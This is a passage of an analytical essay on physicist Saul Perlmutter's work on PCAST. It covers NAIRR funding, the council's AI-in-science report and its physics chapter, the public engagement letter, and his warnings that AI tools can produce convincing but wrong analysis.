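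The award comes to $7 million a year, against the task force's estimate of $500 million. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because the award pays for coordination. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money cannot go directly to research or new infrastructure, and federal agencies and companies provide the computing. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will work with the operations centre. NAIRR has gained the permanence that the council wanted, but these two programmes do not bring it close to the scale, because together they amount to less than a twentieth of the $3 billion that the task force thought it would need.

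### What the report can take credit for

The dates do not support crediting the council with NAIRR's survival. Biden had ordered the pilot in the same executive order that requested the report, and NSF launched it on 24 January 2024, three months before the council voted. GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* covered the report together with the pilot's first allocation of computing resources. The two announcements came at about the same time, but the allocation was already in preparation while the council was finishing its text.

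NSF did not attribute its later decisions to the council either. It presented the regional hubs as a response to Kratsios's report. When it announced the operations centre, it cited demand for the pilot and the pilot's results, and did not mention the 2024 recommendations. The council may have helped NAIRR by adding eminent scientists to its supporters when NAIRR had no dedicated funds. An agency would not necessarily acknowledge that kind of help, so it is hard to demonstrate or rule out.

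On federal data, the council also asked the government to expand existing pilot programmes for secure access, and endorsed data-sharing rules that agencies had already adopted. The responsible-use plans for scientists are more plausibly the council's own idea, but no funding agency is known to have introduced them on its advice.

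## What Perlmutter himself is recorded as saying and writing

Perlmutter spoke near the end of the April 2024 meeting, after colleagues had talked about training teachers and educating the public about AI. PCAST's minutes summarise his remarks in two short paragraphs. He saw an opportunity to step back and remember the need to teach people to think clearly, in science and in daily life. He said the new tools could make people "armed but dangerous". People might use them to produce something that looked like real analysis but answered the wrong question, or might fall into mental traps that graduate students typically need years to learn to watch for.

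Here is an invented example, which is not Perlmutter's. A town official wants to know whether free tutoring raises exam marks, and gives an AI tool a spreadsheet of 200 pupils. The 100 who went to tutoring averaged 68, and the 100 who did not averaged 61. The tool reports a seven-point advantage and finds that chance is unlikely to explain it. The calculations are correct, but they show only that tutored pupils have higher marks, not that tutoring raised them. Suppose the tutored pupils had averaged 67 the year before, and the others 60. Both groups then improved by one point. The tutored pupils scored higher because stronger pupils had signed up, and there is no sign that the tutoring helped.

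A good AI tool might prompt the user for the earlier marks. An official who knows about this trap would look for them anyway, but one who doesn't depends on the tool's prompt.

Perlmutter told the council that educators had started to develop courses to deal with this, in which students use AI to solve a problem and the teacher then gets them to see the traps they have fallen into. The minutes do not include the names of these courses or any results, so it is unclear how well they work. They may also become harder to teach as AI improves, because the class needs problems on which the tools still mislead people. Problems like the tutoring one may stay useful longest, because the official's mistake was in choosing what to compare.

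He was more hopeful about AI's ability to translate jargon, which he thought could help people outside the sciences work with scientific ideas and help researchers work with colleagues in other fields. This is in tension with his warning, because the newcomers AI would help are the people least likely to know a field's pitfalls. An outsider could ask a chatbot to explain DeepMind's paper on new materials and still not learn that specialists such as Greene doubted the paper was useful to them.

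### The letter on public engagement

Perlmutter's best-documented work for the council came nine months earlier and concerned public engagement (two-way exchange between scientists, agencies and citizens) rather than AI. He, Sato and Venables led a group of seven that drafted a letter to the president on the subject. Horvitz and Tao were in both this group and the AI group. When Zuber introduced the letter on 27 July 2023, she mentioned AI only as one of several subjects on which people need accurate information.

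Sato explained the group's reasons, and Perlmutter presented its two recommendations, which PCAST's minutes for July 2023 set out:

1. The president should issue "a clarion call" to federal agencies to make communication and public engagement a core part of their mission. Agencies should include experts on engagement in senior-level decisions.
2. The government should create an office to help agencies with this work. Its staff would know the relevant social science, the digital tools and the federal rules on collecting information from the public. The models were the US Digital Service and 18F, two teams of technologists that helped other parts of the government.

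The council unanimously approved its *Letter to the President on Advancing Public Engagement with the Sciences* (PCAST, 2023), which is dated 29 August, and sent it that day. The letter described public trust in scientists as generally high. But McKenzie reported in *PCAST Urges Science Agencies to Step Up Public Engagement* (2023) that it also pointed to low trust in institutions among younger people, marginalised racial and ethnic communities, and people with less education and income.

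Perlmutter also told the meeting why the group had rejected one criticism of its draft, a suggestion that engagement experts should merely "have input to" policy. The group kept its stronger wording because it wanted agencies to move from one-way communication to real participation.

A second concern was that a new office could drain resources from the agencies' own efforts. Perlmutter replied that the recommendation began by saying the office should supplement those efforts, not replace them. Agencies also found it difficult to build this expertise themselves. The office could recruit specialists, lend them out and perhaps eventually let agencies hire them.

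The second half of this reply is stronger. A sentence in a letter cannot stop a budget office from cutting an agency's engagement staff once a central team exists, but a shared pool of specialists would help agencies that could not attract their own.

Press asked about guardrails against an administration pressuring the office to misrepresent science, or to consult the public with the outcome already decided. Sato answered first, saying the office would be a nucleus of credibility, transparency and neutrality that could survive different administrations. Perlmutter added that the group had designed the office to have more capacity to listen to communities, rather than just to speak.

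An office that mainly listens would be a poor instrument of propaganda, but a government can use what the office learns about people to aim its messages at them. Neither answer included a rule or legal protection that would prevent this. The group's two models, the US Digital Service and 18F, also proved vulnerable to a change of president. In January 2025 Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, and the General Services Administration closed 18F about six weeks later.

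Paula Hammond, a chemical engineer at MIT, asked how to address misinformation without losing a community's trust. Perlmutter said it helps to have a dialogue under way before confronting the misinformation, because people then react differently to learning they were misinformed and may be more willing to change their minds.

Of his recorded remarks to the council, this one comes closest to the subject of the AI group's first inquiry. He made it five days before the group's original deadline for public submissions on disinformation. The group had asked mostly how to detect false material and identify its source, whereas Perlmutter was talking about the relationship between the people who correct a falsehood and those who believe it. His approach would be useful even when everyone knows where a claim came from, but it takes time, and a fabricated video can spread among people no agency has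 ever talked to. The minutes do not mention any research behind his answer.

By 9 May 2024 there were some responses to report. PCAST's slides for a meeting of the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel that day, which Perlmutter most likely presented as the only physicist among the three co-leads, list three:

- The General Services Administration had brought together representatives of 16 federal agencies to discuss public engagement, especially the two-way kind.
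- The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, was asking for comments on a government-wide framework for public participation.
- The two bodies were running a competition to gather evidence on public participation.

According to the slides, the letter inspired the meeting of agencies. The slides list the other two as responses without explaining the connection, so the budget office may already have planned them. All three fit the first recommendation better than the second, and none of them is the new office.

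In *This Is Also a Time of Great Possibility and Great Capability*, an interview from summer 2024, Galvin asked Perlmutter whether serving on the council had changed his thinking about policymaking. Perlmutter said that advice was "unlikely to be instantaneously effective" and that years might pass before people absorbed it. He gave the example of an earlier council's recommendation to make hearing aids easier to buy, which the government had only recently put into effect.

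In the same interview he praised deliberative polling, in which a random sample of the population questions experts and discusses an issue for many hours before reaching a view. The engagement group had consulted Art O'Leary of the Electoral Commission in Ireland, which is well known for its citizens' assemblies. Perlmutter's enthusiasm for the method fits a letter that asked agencies to listen, but his colleagues may have shared that enthusiasm.

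### The physics chapter

The report on AI in research has a chapter of about two pages on fundamental physics, the subject closest to Perlmutter's own work. The chapter describes three main uses of AI.

The first is faster simulation, as in climate science. To test a theory of the universe, cosmologists simulate the telescope observations it predicts and compare them with real ones. According to PCAST, AI can closely approximate the results of a month of this supercomputer work in less than a minute. This allows researchers to scan millions of possible theories for those that match the data.

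The approximation is most reliable for universes like those in the AI model's training simulations. A surprising theory may fall outside that range, so researchers would still want to run the slow simulation for the most promising candidates. In its climate chapter, the council explained that conventional simulations should be used to check AI models, which are faster but sometimes inaccurate. It did not repeat this caution for physics, where it applies just as much.

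AI can also search for anomalies. A model learns what ordinary events look like in data with more variables than people can easily track, and researchers then look for rare events that don't fit the pattern. Particle physicists have held competitions to find the best method, and the winners used AI. An odd event may be a new particle or a fault in the detector, so physicists still have to investigate what the search finds.

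The third use is still mostly an aim. Physicists need to know how certain a result is, and the council wanted AI systems that give probabilities instead of a single answer. In its example, a system shown a photograph would put the chance that it shows a cat at 69 per cent, an aardvark at 22 per cent, a blimp at 8 per cent and a refrigerator at 1 per cent. For a measurement, the system would give a range of values that has, say, a 95 per cent chance of containing the true one.

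Such numbers are only useful if they are calibrated. Of the photographs that the system gives a 69 per cent chance of showing a cat, about 69 in 100 should show one. Even then, the system can only divide the odds among the possibilities it includes. The four in the example add up to 100 per cent, so the chance of a fox is set at zero. This is a serious limitation in a field that hopes to find things nobody has thought of, and one reason physicists would also need the search for anomalies.

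The chapter also says that by the late 2030s, AI might help astronomers find evidence of repeated Big Bangs in a decade of data from the Roman Space Telescope. The council presented this as an illustration and admitted that the real discoveries would be very different.

### Did Perlmutter write it?

Perlmutter may have drafted this chapter. He was the only member of the AI group then working mainly in cosmology, and he led a science team for the Roman telescope. The chapter mentions the accelerating expansion of the universe, with an exclamation mark, but doesn't name who discovered it. It also cites two papers by Biwei Dai and Uroš Seljak, who is a colleague of Perlmutter's at Berkeley.

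The chapter ends with the point about jargon that Perlmutter made at the April meeting. The similarity alone proves little, because he was speaking about a finished report that he had presumably read, and he may have been repeating the chapter.

Better evidence comes from an earlier statement by Perlmutter in *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines*, a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). The chapter collects scientists' brief accounts of how AI is affecting their fields, edited from their remarks at two retreats, in November 2023 and February 2024. Perlmutter's account, which carries his name alone, begins with fast simulations that let physicists search for rare solutions they would never have considered otherwise, then discusses statistics and the translation of jargon. All three subjects are in the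 council's physics chapter, and he spoke about them while the AI group was working on its report.

Other members could also have written the chapter. Press spent much of his career in astrophysics and did well-known work on how galaxies form. He and Horvitz attended the retreats, so either could have taken Perlmutter's points back to the group. The statement lacks several of the chapter's more distinctive passages, including the cat, the competitions to find anomalies and the repeating universe.

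PCAST did not name the author of any chapter of the report. It said that the members of the working group "participated in the preparation" of the report, and it thanked staff at a research institute for help with research and analysis. Perlmutter did not mention the chapter in his statement for the retreats or in his interview with Galvin, which covered both the council and AI.

Perlmutter probably supplied much of the chapter's content and may well have written the first draft. This is an inference from his expertise and the timing of his remarks, and a statement from him or one of the co-leads could prove it wrong. It is too weak to justify quoting any sentence of the chapter as his.

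### His book, interviews and other statements

The "armed but dangerous" remark clearly came from an argument Perlmutter had been making for years without any reference to AI. He told Galvin that scientists at his laboratory used to discuss politics over lunch with "a whole different vocabulary of ideas" from the one in the newspapers. They had picked it up by working alongside other scientists during and after their doctorates, not in any physics, chemistry or biology course that he knew of. He helped to create his Berkeley course to teach these habits of thought directly, and it led to *Third Millennium Thinking* (2024), a book he wrote with the philosopher John Campbell and the social psychologist Robert MacCoun.

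One habit he described to Galvin is blind analysis. Particle physicists found evidence that they tended to stop looking for errors once they got the result they expected, so many now hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking the data and software. Likewise, if the official with the spreadsheet hoped that tutoring worked, they would have little reason to question a seven-point advantage, especially one presented in a neat chart.

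Perlmutter worried that people would use AI to automate scientific work without the safety engineering they would put into a car's brakes. He wanted them to ask how the automation could fail, how they would know it was failing, and what would catch the failure. The council's proposal for responsible-use plans has the same purpose, although it is not known whether he suggested it.

The council wanted researchers to share models and data much more widely, but Perlmutter was more cautious. He had pushed hard for open software in cosmology, but he told Galvin that the campaign had almost been too successful. When everyone uses the same program, its bugs are "dramatically more difficult" to find, because there are no longer several competing programs whose results have to agree. The council worried about science depending on a few AI companies. Perlmutter's experience suggests that depending on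 one free, public model could also be risky, and that a shared resource such as NAIRR should offer several independent models.

In his statement for the retreats, Perlmutter raised a different risk. Jamieson and colleagues record his concern about "idea feedback loops", in which developers train AI on the work of people who had used the previous generation of AI. Acemoglu had described a similar loop to the council in May 2023, at a meeting Perlmutter attended. Perlmutter may have remembered it, but the idea was also common among AI researchers. He did not yet know whether AI could usefully suggest what was missing from a set of scientific papers.

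His later remarks on AI are mostly about learning. In December 2025 he appeared on *In Good Company*, a podcast hosted by the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The programme's own page, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Saul Perlmutter*, concentrates on doubt, humility and productive disagreement and does not mention AI. But a blog post about the episode, *Nobel Laureate Discusses Artificial Intelligence's Role in Critical Thinking Education* (2025), reports that he compared AI with calculators and worried that students might think they had learned the basics before they had, and start to rely on AI too soon.

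Briefly's *A Nobel Prize-winning physicist explains how to use AI* gives a similar account, in which the greatest danger of AI is that it creates an illusion of understanding. It also quotes him as saying that, for people who already know many ways to think about a problem, AI can often help "find the bit of information that you need".

These second-hand accounts are reliable only for the gist, which is consistent with what he told the council. His emphasis has changed a little. In April 2024 he was concerned about bad analysis that looks good, and by the end of 2025 he was also worried about how relying on it affects a person's judgment.

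Researchers have since run into a version of this problem themselves. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of a leading theoretical computer science conference wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission now needs a video of an author explaining the work.

The committee's experience supports Perlmutter's concern about understanding, and suggests that years of training do not remove the problem. It gives weaker support to his original warning that the analysis may be wrong. A theorem can be correct even if its author cannot explain it, and a computer can often check the proof. But the town official's calculations were correct and compared the wrong things, which a proof checker would not have caught.
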